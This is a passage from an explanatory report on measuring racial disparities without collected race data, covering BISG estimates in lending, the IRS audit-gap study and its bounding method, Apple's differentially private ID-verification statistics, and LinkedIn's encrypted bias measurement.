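The critics had good reason to doubt the size of the estimated gap, but the mortgage studies could not show that the figure for Ally was too high. Whether an estimate is too high or too low depends on how the evaluator uses the probabilities and how borrowers fare compared with their neighbours. If dealers charged Black customers more than white customers from the same street, weighting by the probabilities would tend to understate the difference. Asking borrowers their race would have been the best way to settle the question, but Regulation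 B generally prevented lenders from doing so.

Compensation was harder still. Weighted estimates can describe a group without deciding who belongs to it, but the government had to decide which individuals to pay. If it had paid everyone who, like Smith, had a 72% probability of belonging to the group, about 28 in every 100 payments would have gone to someone outside the group.

### Labels that borrowers don't know about

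BISG uses a name and address that the lender already has, which avoids the bias that comes from relying on borrowers who volunteer their race. But it also means that no borrower has consented. Most will never find out that their lender has estimated their race, and those placed in the wrong group can't correct the error.

BISG reveals less than a private record would, because anyone with a customer list can make similar estimates using public census tables and free software. Deleting the probabilities after a test therefore gives limited protection, but it is still worth doing because of the risk of reuse that Andrus and Villeneuve describe. A lender can reduce that risk by letting only the testing team calculate the probabilities and keeping only the group totals. LinkedIn goes further and encrypts its BISG estimates.

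The objection is strongest when a company acts on its guess about a particular person. It is weaker when a test produces only group totals and leads the lender to fix a model that was harming people in those groups. But a test that misses two-thirds of a gap, as in the two-area example, may not help them, and a lender could cite the low figure as evidence that its model is fair.

Asking people their race would be more respectful and usually more accurate than inferring it, but voluntary answers have their own bias. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez cite research showing that whether people report their race is related to their economic circumstances. A lender could use the self-testing exception to ask a sample of applicants and compare their answers with its BISG estimates. If the people who answered resembled other applicants, the comparison would show roughly how much of the gap BISG was missing.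 The lender could also tell all its customers that it estimates race to test for discrimination, which the ban on asking doesn't prohibit.

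## The US tax agency and audits of Black taxpayers

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record taxpayers' race, so it could treat racial groups unequally without knowing it. In 2023 a team of university and government researchers reported that the IRS was auditing Black taxpayers roughly three to five times as often as everyone else. They inferred race from names and addresses, as lenders do, but calculated a range for the gap in audit rates instead of relying on one biased figure.

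### Why the IRS holds no race data

US federal agencies have practised a form of data minimisation since the Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after Watergate, partly to prevent the government from building a central database on its citizens. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains how the Act limits the measurement of bias. An agency may collect personal information only if it is "relevant and necessary" to the agency's purpose, and generally may not give it to another agency without the person's written consent. There are exceptions for statistical research, staff who need the data for their work, and "routine uses" compatible with the original purpose, but none mentions bias. An agency could call a bias test statistical research, but that might limit how far it could use the data to improve its programme.

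The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 also makes it slow to add a question to a form. An agency usually has to consult the public and get approval from OMB, the White House budget office.

The Treasury Department, which includes the IRS, interprets the law as letting the IRS collect only the demographic details that the tax code explicitly allows, and race isn't one of them. The Census Bureau has race data, but confidentiality laws restrict linking census and tax records. The two agencies can share data for particular statistical projects after long legal reviews. Tax experts also feared that some people would stop filing returns if the form asked their race, even if auditors never saw the answers.

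### What agencies said when ordered to look for disparities

On his first day in office in January 2021, President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess whether their programmes served racial and other groups fairly. Gupta and colleagues read the agencies' 25 available action plans and found that 21 cited missing demographic data as an obstacle. Eight agencies committed to changing their forms, four proposed linking their records with another agency's, two planned surveys and one was inferring race. Thirteen offered only partial or general plans, or none.

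The researchers also studied ten agencies that handle very large numbers of claims. None systematically collected demographic data that it could link to its programme's results. At four of them, the law barred them from collecting this data for some or all programmes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, stops the Agriculture Department from asking about race for many farm loans.

Some of the barriers were technical. In 2011 the Agriculture Department banned its staff from judging farmers' race by appearance, but in 2019 its database still required an entry for race. In one subsidy programme, employees' guesses made up more than two-thirds of the race records. The Department of Veterans Affairs had demographic data, but in separate systems that did not work together.

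Other obstacles were bureaucratic. A plan to test race and ethnicity questions on some Medicare enrolment forms stalled because of the consultation that the Paperwork Reduction Act requires, and officials also spoke of a "feeling of risk". Some agencies, and the private firms that would have collected data for them, resisted because evidence of bias could bring bad publicity or lawsuits.

Privacy statutes may be blamed too much for the difficulty of linking records. In a 2018 survey of 79 federal respondents, 47 said that laws against sharing data made linkage hard, but 66 cited other regulations and policies, some of which agencies could presumably change themselves. Gupta and colleagues want Congress to allow record linkage for measuring bias, as long as the staff who see the data don't decide anyone's claim. They found almost no opposition on privacy grounds in 531 public responses to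 a request for comments on Biden's order. However, people who answer a government request about racial equity are unlikely to be typical, and those most likely to distrust a question about race may not have responded.

### Race estimates for 148 million tax returns

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 148 million returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 audits that followed. The first version appeared in January 2023, and the revised version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* changed some figures.

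The researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black with the version of BISG that includes first names. Mortgage records supplied the racial make-up of first names, the 2010 census that of surnames, and a Census Bureau survey that of neighbourhoods with about 600 to 3,000 people. For the 27% of returns missing at least one of the three, the researchers used whatever remained. The average probability was 12.2%, the same as the Black share of the US population. But only 4.4% of taxpayers had a probability of 90% or more, so the method could not identify most Black taxpayers with high confidence.

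### How two wrong estimates can enclose the right one

In the two-area example from the lending section, the true gap between the groups is 10 percentage points, but the weighted estimate is only 3.6. Elzayn and colleagues also used a linear regression, which fits a straight line relating the error rate to the probability of belonging to group B. In the example, the probability rises from 0.2 in one area to 0.8 in the other, and the error rate rises from 7% to 13%. The line through these two points gives an error rate of 5% at a probability of zero and 15% at a probability of one, which are the true rates for the two groups.

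The regression is right in this case because each group's error rate is the same in both areas. If living in the mostly-B area itself caused errors, the regression would wrongly attribute some of that effect to group membership. The table adds two versions of the example in which the area affects the error rate.

| Effect of living in the mostly-B area | True gap, in points | Weighted estimate | Regression estimate |
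|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3.6 | 10 |
| Adds 2 points to everyone's error rate | 11.2 | 4.8 | 13.3 |
| Takes 2 points off everyone's error rate | 8.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |

When the area adds errors, the true gap lies between the two estimates. When it removes them, both estimates are too low.

Elzayn and colleagues derived the general rule. A, Y and p have the same meanings as in the lending section, except that in the tax study Y marks an audit instead of an error. With a large sample:

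weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(A, Y | p)] ÷ (P(B) × (1 − P(B)))

regression gap = true gap + E[Cov(p, Y | A)] ÷ Var(p)

The weighted formula is Chen and colleagues' formula with p in place of Z, and its covariance is again positive if group B does worse than comparable people. The covariance in the regression formula is positive if, within each group, people with a higher estimated probability have more errors. If both covariances are positive, the weighted gap is too small and the regression gap is too large. If both are negative, the reverse is true. In either case, the true gap lies between the two estimates. If the covariances have opposite signs, both estimates err in the same direction, as in the last row of the table.

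The probabilities must also be accurate on average, so that about 30% of the people assigned a probability of 0.3 belong to the group.

The two estimates come from the same data, and the weighted gap always equals the regression gap multiplied by Var(p) ÷ (P(B) × (1 − P(B))), which is 0.36 in all three rows. The estimates therefore always have the same sign, so their agreement is not evidence that a gap exists. The multiplier is closer to one when names and addresses separate the groups well, which makes the range narrower.

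### Checking the conditions against voters' own answers

An evaluator can't test these conditions without knowing some people's race. Elzayn and colleagues used North Carolina's public voter register, which records voters' self-reported race. Treasury staff found about 2.5 million taxpayers on the register by matching names and addresses.

Both covariances were positive and statistically significant (p < 0.01). Among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS had audited those who said they were Black more often. Within each racial group, audits also became more common as the estimated probability rose. The researchers had expected both results. The first could arise because Black Americans are less likely to be married, unmarried parents may face more audits, and a name and address don't fully reveal who is married. The second could arise because people with distinctively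 Black names tend to have lower incomes, and the IRS audits poorer people more over part of the income range.

The researchers found similar results when they reweighted the sample to resemble the whole country and when they examined six other states, although they could match fewer taxpayers in those states. The conditions did not hold for everyone. Among people who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes, the researchers could not establish the sign of the covariance in the regression formula, and the true gap for this group in North Carolina was slightly larger than the regression estimate. The estimate may also not be an upper limit for people with high incomes and for married couples who claim the credit together.

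For all taxpayers, the weighted estimate of the audit rate was 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The regression estimate of the gap was 1.34 percentage points. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Results were similar for four other tax years and for estimates of race based on location alone.

The gap in audit rates was 2.0 to 2.9 percentage points among EITC claimants, but only 0.1 to 0.2 points among everyone else. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audits claimants more often, but that accounted for only about a fifth of the overall gap. Unequal audit rates among claimants accounted for 70–73%, although this share ranges from 32% to 83% under other reasonable ways of dividing up the gap.

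### The choice of what to predict

Software chose most of the EITC returns for audit, and race was not one of its inputs. Black claimants might have been audited more because they underreported more tax. The IRS's ordinary audits can't be used to test this because they cover only returns that looked suspicious, so the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had assigned at random for research. Black claimants did tend to underreport more, but they were also audited more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

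The researchers then used the random audits to simulate different ways of choosing returns to audit, holding the total number of audits constant. Some simulations targeted the largest overclaims of the EITC and two similar credits, while others targeted the most underreported tax of any kind, including tax on hidden income. The rates below are weighted estimates.

| How returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
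|---|---|---|
| The IRS's real choices for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Most predicted underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Most actual underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing what the model predicted reversed the gap, because overclaimed credits and underreported tax tend to involve different mistakes. Overclaimed credits often involve a child whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim. By the weighted estimate, 27% of Black claimants' returns contained such an error, compared with 16% of others'. The rules may contribute to this difference, since someone who helps support an unmarried partner's child often can't claim that child. The largest amounts of underreported tax came mostly from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black.

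The prediction model seems to have made the gap worse. Choosing audits with perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed credits would still produce a gap of 1.1 points, but the IRS's actual choices produced a gap of about 2 points. One likely cause is that the IRS uses birth records to check who a child's parents are, and those records were missing the father's details more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

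Congress does not require the IRS to put credit overclaims first, but there are reasons to do so. About a quarter of EITC payments are improper, and two-thirds of audits of claimants take place before the refund goes out, when stopping a wrong payment is easier. Most of these audits are also cheap. They cost the IRS $23 each in staff time, compared with about $370 for an audit of a claimant with substantial business income. If the IRS pursued total underreported tax instead, the share of audits aimed at claimants with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, which implies an average cost of about $345 instead of $33. But the average underreporting found per audit would rise from about $6,000 to $10,000, which is much more than the added cost.

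### The access this required

The researchers found a serious gap without asking any taxpayer's race, but they relied on North Carolina voters who had given their race to register to vote, not for a study of tax audits. Without those voters' data, the researchers would have had two estimates and no good reason to think the truth lay between them. The taxpayers had no choice about supplying their data, because the law requires most people with an income to file a return.

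As a precaution, Treasury economists handled the steps that needed names and gave the other researchers anonymised results, and the department checked the findings before publication. The department keeps demographic data with its tax analysts and away from the IRS's audit staff. The government already held these taxpayers' incomes, addresses and family details, so the study added fairly little to what it knew about any one person. An audit can freeze a poor family's refund for months, so the intrusion seems justified here, though it would be harder to justify for a trivial gap.

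The bigger weakness is that this kind of study needs the agency's permission. Two of the study's eight authors worked for the IRS and the Treasury. The IRS also showed members of the team how it selects returns but did not let them publish the details, because taxpayers could use them to avoid audits. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the explanation for the gap. There is a little more evidence for the gap itself, which a separate working paper also found among residents of tax-subsidised apartments.

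### Bounds from separate datasets

Most evaluators will never have this kind of access. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for organisations that have only two incomplete datasets. A bank might know its applicants' savings and occupations, while a public census table shows how occupation varies with ethnicity. The method calculates the gap in loan approvals for each combination of savings, occupation and ethnicity that is consistent with both datasets. The smallest and largest results are the bounds on the gap.

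The researchers tested this on 25,000 simulated cases, and the bounds contained the true gap every time. They also tried using the average of all the possible gaps as a single estimate. Its mean error was only −0.2 percentage points because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The standard deviation of the errors was about 15 points, so an evaluator with a single case could be badly wrong. The tests used only three variables with two values each, because the number of calculations grows exponentially as variables are added.

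The two-area example shows how wide such bounds can be. If an evaluator knows only each area's error rate and the share of its residents in group B, group B could have made all of the errors or none of them. The gap could be anything from −20 to 20 points, and weighting the possibilities equally gives an average of zero, although the true gap is 10. Elzayn and colleagues also found that bounds that make no assumptions were too wide to show even which group faced more audits in the tax data. They got a narrower range by using the two conditions, which they could check only because they had some self-reported labels.

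### What the IRS changed

The IRS's commissioner acknowledged the racial gap in May 2023. The agency began using a new scoring model for EITC returns in 2024 and planned two trials of machine-learning models, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report from the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. One of them looks for false business expenses, to test the researchers' finding that doing so would raise more money and reduce the gap. The IRS also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing details about parents, which helped more with mothers than with fathers. It was also trying information from healthcare tax forms, according to an advisory subcommittee's letter to the Treasury Department (2024).

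The largest immediate change was a drop in audits. The division that handles most EITC audits began 86,521 of them in fiscal year 2024, 53% fewer than the year before. This spares many Black taxpayers an audit but doesn't necessarily make selection fairer. If the 2014 audit rates for Black and other claimants both fell by 53%, to 1.41% and 0.49%, the gap would shrink from 2 percentage points to 0.9, but Black claimants would still be audited at 2.9 times the rate of other claimants.

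TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the gap. The IRS itself now infers race from names and addresses, but it was waiting for most of the new audits to close before reporting whether the new model had helped. It agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year, as far as "law and regulation" allowed.

### Federal policy since 2025

By then President Trump had revoked the order that pushed agencies to measure disparities. He did so on his first day back in office, through *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025). Another order that month directed OMB to end agencies' equity action plans as far as the law allowed, according to a policy tracker from Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law programme (EELP). Neither order changed the Privacy Act, so agencies still faced the old obstacles but no longer had the main instruction to overcome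 them.

The government has also slowed its work on race statistics. In 2024 OMB adopted more detailed racial and ethnic categories for federal data, but New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that by December 2025 officials were considering dropping them. In March 2026 OMB (2026) gave agencies another year, until 28 March 2027, to submit their plans for adopting the standards.

Inferring race could also become harder under a September 2026 proposal to remove the race question from the census, which Wang (2026) reported in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*. It was still only a proposal in November, when Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, described a warning that the change would also weaken most other government surveys, because they use the census as a benchmark. The IRS's method depends on census figures for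 surnames and on a survey for neighbourhoods. If the 2030 census doesn't ask about race, the agency could keep using the older tables, but they would become less accurate as people moved and the population changed.

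## Apple's digital identity cards and noisy group statistics

In 2022 Apple began letting people in some US states add a driving licence or state identity card to the Wallet app on an iPhone. Users have to prove that the card is theirs, and Apple and the states wanted to know whether this process failed more often for some groups than for others. Unlike the IRS, which can't ask taxpayers their race, Apple could ask its users for demographic details. It invited them to share a few, and each phone added random noise to the data before sending them.

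Villeneuve, Park and McCullough use the feature as a case study in *Eyes Off My Data*, a white paper from the Partnership on AI. They held two three-hour online workshops for 38 experts on privacy, fairness and discrimination, and spoke to Apple staff every week. The Partnership paid for the work, but Apple is one of its founding members and donors, and an Apple employee sat on its board. The workshops discussed the method in general and did not try to judge how well Apple's assessment had worked. By November 2025 the feature was available in 12 states and Puerto Rico, according to Privacy Guides' *Apple Launches 'Digital ID' Feature Nationwide in the United States* (2025).

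### What users shared, and who saw it

To add a card, the user photographs both sides of it, takes a selfie and makes a few head movements, which help catch anyone holding up a photograph or wearing a mask. The phone and Apple's servers check that the selfie shows a live person. The state then compares the selfie with the photograph in its records and approves or refuses the request, as Apple explains in its security guide.

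At the end of this process, Apple asks whether the user will share some demographic data. The white paper gives age range and sex as examples, and Apple also mentions the skin tone that appears in the selfie. Apple's December 2025 privacy notice, *IDs in Wallet & Privacy*, adds race or ethnicity "if available". The phone reports these details together with the state's decision.

Apple tells users that the data will help it and the state check whether outcomes differ between groups, and that it won't connect the data to their identity. Sharing is optional. Apple collects the data for 90 days after the user adds the card, and the user can stop this at any time by turning off "Improve ID Verification" in the phone's settings.

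The noise prevents a lasting record that connects a particular person's demographic details to the state's decision. It doesn't hide a user's age or face from Apple or the state, because both need them to set up the card. Apple temporarily receives the user's name, address, date of birth, selfie and a video of the head movements. The state receives the selfie, pictures of the card and the data in its barcode. Apple deletes the personal details afterwards but may keep a record of whether the verification succeeded.

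A state could probably do part of this assessment without asking anyone, since it already has its licence holders' ages and its own decisions. Its records would cover every request it received, not just those from people who agreed to share. They would miss people who gave up before sending a request, but Apple's survey may miss them too, because someone whose phone keeps rejecting their selfie may never reach the screen with the question. Some refusals are also correct, because some of the people a state turns away are using someone else's card.

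In November 2025, Apple launched a similar digital card based on a US passport (Apple, 2025). Apple decides whether to issue this card, but its privacy notice describes the demographic assessment only for state cards.

### From one phone to a group total

The white paper calls the method "differentially private federated statistics", which combines two separate techniques. Federated statistics means that each phone analyses its own data and the company sees only combined results. Differential privacy means adding enough randomness that the results reveal little about any one person. In general, the two work together like this:

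1. An analyst writes a question, and someone at the company approves it. It might ask whether the phone's owner is a woman over 65 whose request the state refused.
2. Each phone works out the answer from the data stored on it.
3. The phone adds noise to the answer and sends it.
4. A server adds up the answers. With a cryptographic method called secure aggregation, it can learn the total without seeing any single answer.
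5. The analyst corrects the total for the noise and calculates each group's refusal rate.

The third step provides differential privacy, and the second and fourth steps are federated statistics. Without noise, a total for a very small group could still expose someone, and an analyst could ask narrower questions until only one phone matched.

In the central model of differential privacy, a company collects everyone's true answers and adds noise only to the totals, so users have to trust the company with their raw data. In the local model, which Apple describes using, the phone adds noise before sending any data. Villeneuve and colleagues recommend the local model with secure aggregation because it gives users the most protection.

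### How randomised response works

The simplest local method is randomised response, which the statistician S. L. Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. Ligett (2016), in *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response*, teaches a version with coins. The respondent flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. They therefore give the true answer with probability 0.75 and the opposite answer with probability 0.25.

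Suppose people are asked whether a system made an error about them, and the true rate is 15%. Of 1,000 people, 150 experienced an error. About 112 of them say yes, and so do about 212 of the other 850. Only about 35% of the people who say yes experienced an error, so nobody can tell much from one person's answer.

The evaluator can still estimate the rate, because the expected share of yes answers is 0.25 + 0.5 × the true rate. Rearranging this gives:

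estimated rate = 2 × (share who said yes) − 0.5

If 32.5% say yes, the estimate is 15%. This correction uses only the noisy answers, so it doesn't weaken anyone's privacy.

Differential privacy puts a number on the protection. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

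P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. In the local model, each dataset is one person's answer. A person says yes with probability 0.75 if their true answer is yes and 0.25 if it is no. The first probability is three times the second, so e^ε is 3 and ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

Randomised response makes the estimate less precise. Without noise, the standard error for 1,000 people would be √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 1,000), or 1.1 percentage points. With randomised response it is 2 × √(0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 1,000), or 3.0 points, and the evaluator would need about 6,900 people to bring it back to 1.1. A more sophisticated local method wouldn't help much with a single yes-or-no question. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) cites a proof that randomised response makes the best possible use of such answers at a given level of local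 privacy.

### Why small groups lose the most

The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for a group with a true error rate of 15%. Both kinds of noise use ε = ln 3, so the central model adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3 errors to the error count.

| People in the group | No noise | Noise added to the total | Noise added on each phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
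| 100 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 17.1 | 29.6 |

With 1,000 people and noise added on each phone, an evaluator could still detect a threefold difference like the one in the report's opening example. With 50 people, the 95% margin of error is 26 percentage points either way. About one time in eight, so few of the 50 would say yes that the estimated error rate would be negative.

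These figures are for an evaluator who knows which group everyone belongs to. If the phones have to hide that too, estimates for small groups become even noisier. If 100 of 10,000 users belong to a minority and each phone reports its owner's group correctly with probability 0.75, about 75 members will be reported as belonging to the minority, but so will about 2,475 other people. The evaluator can correct for these errors because their rate is known. The same correction isn't possible with BISG, whose errors vary from one neighbourhood to another. But even after the correction, the estimate of the group's size has a standard error of 87 people, so the evaluator could barely tell that a group of 100 existed, let alone measure how often the system failed its members.

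Combining attributes makes this worse still. With two possible groups, ε = ln 3 allows a phone to report the true group 75% of the time. With the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity in Herlihy and colleagues' hospital data, the standard extension of randomised response allows it to report the true combination only 3 times in 34, or about 9% of the time, at the same ε.

Apple's method may differ from those described above, since neither the white paper nor Apple's pages give its value of ε or the exact way it adds noise. With secure aggregation, nobody sees any phone's answer separately, so each phone can add less noise, and the totals could be almost as precise as in the central model.

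### How much accuracy the noise costs in practice

Research on this question is more encouraging for large groups than for small ones. In *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, Juarez and Korolova (2022) designed local methods for measuring performance gaps between groups of phone users. They add noise to the performance score as well as to the group, because a bad score can hint that someone belongs to a group that gets worse results. With ε at 1.86, their method needs about 10 million phones to guarantee, with 99% probability, an error of less than one percentage point in the gap, and about 100,000 for an error of less than ten points. These bounds are cautious, and the method did better in tests, but its error rose quickly for groups that made up less than 1% of users.

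Ten million phones is a realistic number for a keyboard or a voice assistant, but much less so for identity cards in a dozen states, where only some residents have added a card and only some of those agreed to share their data. Each state also makes its own decisions, so a single national figure could hide a problem in one of them. Looking for that problem means dividing the sample by state before dividing it by age, sex or skin tone.

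When the noise goes into the totals instead, the cost is often tiny. Shoham and Ligett (2026), in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio*, worked out how to calculate a margin of error for the ratio between two groups' rates from noisy counts. The variance of the logarithm of the ratio has two parts:

sampling part = 1/X − 1/n₁ + 1/Y − 1/n₂

noise part = σ² × (1/X² + 1/Y²)

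X and Y are the numbers of errors in the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people, and σ² is the variance of the noise. As the counts grow, the noise part shrinks faster than the sampling part. In the opening example, with 150 errors among 1,000 people and 450 among 9,000, noise at ε = ln 3 widens the interval by about 0.5%. If only 5% of users supply labels, and the evaluator finds eight errors among 50 people and 22 among 450, the same noise widens the interval by about 9%.

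Shoham and Ligett conclude that privacy protection affects results most where the statistics were already weak. This is more reassuring for analysts of large groups than for members of small minorities, who are often the people the evaluation is for. The conclusion doesn't apply to randomised response, which in this example requires about seven times as many people, whatever the group's size.

*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives an example in which a group of 100 gets ten times as much relative noise as a group of 10,000. That ratio is consistent with adding noise on each phone. If noise were added to each group's total instead, relative noise would be 100 times as large for the smaller group, although there would be much less noise overall. Slides on *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, from the US standards agency NIST, warn that the greater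 relative noise in smaller groups can create or amplify systemic bias.

*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulates outside audits of two models, one predicting whether people would reoffend and the other whether they had health coverage. Tables of totals with differentially private noise gave reliable estimates of the gaps between groups, except when the sample or ε was very small. Estimates from individual records that the organisation had cut down or anonymised before sharing could be much less reliable. An auditor who only needs to compare groups may therefore learn more from a noisy table than from anonymised records, though the table is less useful for finding the cause of a gap.

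Companies can also combine noise with encryption. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn randomises its members' self-reported race before using it in an encrypted calculation.

### What the workshops found missing

The workshop participants approved of several of Apple's choices, including the 90-day limit, the plain explanation to users, and the company's oversight of the questions analysts could ask. But they said that protecting privacy was not enough to deal with the risks of collecting demographic data, let alone the risks of biased systems.

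One concern for Villeneuve and colleagues was who defines the categories. They advise companies to research which groups matter for a particular product, with help from the people concerned, and to let users check any label that software has assigned to them. Apple takes labels from the identity card, so a non-binary person whose card says "female" would count as a woman. Users can review the information in their settings, but the state decides whether to change what a card says. Apple does not list disability among the attributes, although some disabilities make it hard to take a clear selfie or turn one's head on request.

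The company also chooses ε. The white paper describes values up to 1 as highly private, values from 2 to 10 as giving some privacy and values above 10 as giving little or none. With randomised response, a phone would report the true answer 73% of the time at ε = 1 and 99.995% of the time at ε = 10. A company could honestly advertise both settings as differential privacy, so the term means little to users unless the company publishes ε.

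Repeated questions also reduce privacy, because their ε values add up. If an analyst asked a phone the same yes-or-no question 11 times, with new coin flips each time, the total ε would be about 12 and the majority answer would be true 97% of the time. Villeneuve and colleagues therefore suggest setting one limit for all the questions asked in a given period, such as a month.

No value of ε is neutral, because a low one can make a small group disappear from the results and a high one exposes people who may already face more surveillance than others. The white paper recommends prioritizing the people most at risk from the system, and notes that some small groups may prefer less privacy if it lets the company see how badly the system treats them. That is a reasonable choice, but Apple's users could only accept or refuse the level Apple had set.

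Adding noise doesn't correct for people who refuse to answer, either. The white paper cites research in which a citizenship question on a US census form led people to skip more questions and report fewer Hispanic members of their household. Strong privacy protections might persuade some of them to answer, provided they understand and trust those protections.

Limiting how long data is kept can also shrink the sample. Villeneuve and colleagues imagine a religious minority with 20 members among 500 users. If the company keeps data for only 30 days, all 20 might have to agree within the same month before the evaluator could analyse the group. Keeping data for two years would solve this, but would also let analysts query each phone many more times than its owner might expect.

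Privacy guarantees for individuals don't cover harms that fall on a whole group. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result, but differential privacy doesn't count this as a breach, because it would have happened whether or not that smoker took part. Similarly, if a study found that states refused cards to one ethnic group more often, some readers might conclude that the group commits more fraud. That suspicion would fall on every member, including those who had declined to share their data.

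Like Andrus and colleagues, the participants wanted companies to make sure someone would fix any gap. This is especially difficult for Apple because the states make the final decision. Apple can improve its instructions for taking a selfie, but it can't change how a state compares faces. Since the assessment doesn't record who was refused, neither Apple nor the state could use it to find the people affected and offer them another try.

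Apple doesn't appear to have published any results, so outsiders don't know how many users agreed to share their data, whether any state refused some groups more often, or whether the numbers were large enough to detect a difference.

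## LinkedIn's encrypted measurement of race and ethnicity

Unlike Apple, LinkedIn has published both a detailed account of how it measures gaps between groups and some of its results. It uses AI to recommend jobs, rank posts and help recruiters find candidates. It tests these systems for racial bias with BISG, the surname-and-address method that US lenders use, and does the calculations on encrypted data so that no team sees a member's identity, race estimate and results together. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Pillai, 2024) introduced the method but demonstrated it without the encrypted calculations. In June 2026, Osoba and colleagues reported using the full version on two of LinkedIn's ranking systems.

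### Why the survey was not enough

LinkedIn invites its US members to state their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey, and about 6% have done so. That is a lot of people, but too few for some tests. One test compares candidates in neighbouring positions on a ranked list. If 6% of candidates have answered the survey, both candidates will have answered in only about 0.36% of pairs (0.06 × 0.06).

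Members who answer the survey also differ from those who don't. In an internal analysis of survey respondents, about 35% of white members and 33% of Black members held senior jobs. When LinkedIn used BISG on a random sample of US members, the figures were 23% and 22%. Osoba and colleagues attribute the difference to the make-up of the two samples. BISG's errors are unlikely to explain it, because they mainly assign people to the wrong group, and the estimates for all six groups were between 21% and 23%.

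LinkedIn first tried to correct for this statistically, using estimates of how likely different members were to answer. The corrected results showed the right direction of the gaps, but LinkedIn struggled to get their size right, which it needed to decide what to do about them. It would also have had to recalibrate the correction for every AI system it tested.

In another early design, LinkedIn would have randomly altered some demographic survey answers and stored all the answers in one shared, encrypted file. LinkedIn rejected this because the design would have required keeping sensitive data permanently or letting analysts work on unencrypted records that identified people.

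After these attempts, and advice from outside experts, LinkedIn adopted four principles:

- Use as little personal data as possible.
- Never assign a member to a single race. Calculate only probabilities, and delete them after each test.
- Protect the calculation from unauthorised access and from attempts to trace the estimates back to people.
- Keep no lasting link between members and racial labels, even deliberately falsified ones, partly because the labels may be wrong.

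The four do not include asking members for permission, and LinkedIn estimates race for members who never answered the survey, including any who saw the question and chose not to answer.

### How two teams compare groups without pooling their data

The method involves two teams at LinkedIn. The testing team, which works on responsible AI, holds the race probabilities. The product team holds the AI system's scores and what happened afterwards. A test goes like this:

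1. The testing team prepares six probabilities for each member, one for each racial or ethnic category. It combines BISG estimates with the survey answers, after randomly changing about 5% of those answers.
2. It encrypts the members' ID numbers and their probabilities with separate keys, sends both to the product team and deletes its unencrypted copy.
3. The product team encrypts the ID numbers a second time, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
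4. The product team encrypts its own ID numbers and results and sends those too.
5. The testing team adds its encryption to the product team's ID numbers. It matches the two tables on the doubly encrypted numbers and then deletes those numbers.
6. It decrypts the probabilities, which no longer have ID numbers attached, and uses them to calculate weighted totals of the results, which are still encrypted.
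7. The product team decrypts the totals and calculates each group's average.

The random changes in the first step are a form of randomised response with an ε of 4.5, which gives fairly weak protection by itself. LinkedIn relies more on encryption and deletion. A survey answer could also stand out because it would appear as a near-certainty, while BISG's estimates are less certain. To hide survey answers, the testing team lowers every probability above 82.5% by a small random amount.

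The matching in the fifth step is called private set intersection. It works because the teams can encrypt an ID number in either order and get the same result. Suppose a member's number is 5, the testing team's secret key is 3 and the product team's is 7. To encrypt a number, each team raises it to the power of its key, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. If the testing team goes first, it calculates 5³, which is 125, and keeps the remainder, 10. The product team then turns 10 into 14. If the product team goes first, it turns 5 into 17, and the testing team then turns 17 into 14. The teams can therefore find the same member in both tables without showing each other the original number. LinkedIn uses a more secure version of this calculation, with keys far too large to guess. The shuffle in the third step stops the testing team from using the order of the rows to work out which members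 are in the product team's data.

The sixth step uses additive homomorphic encryption. This lets someone add encrypted numbers together, or multiply them by known numbers, without decrypting them. LinkedIn uses a system that the cryptographer Pascal Paillier published in 1999. It encrypts a number m by calculating:

g^m × r^n, then dividing by n² and keeping the remainder

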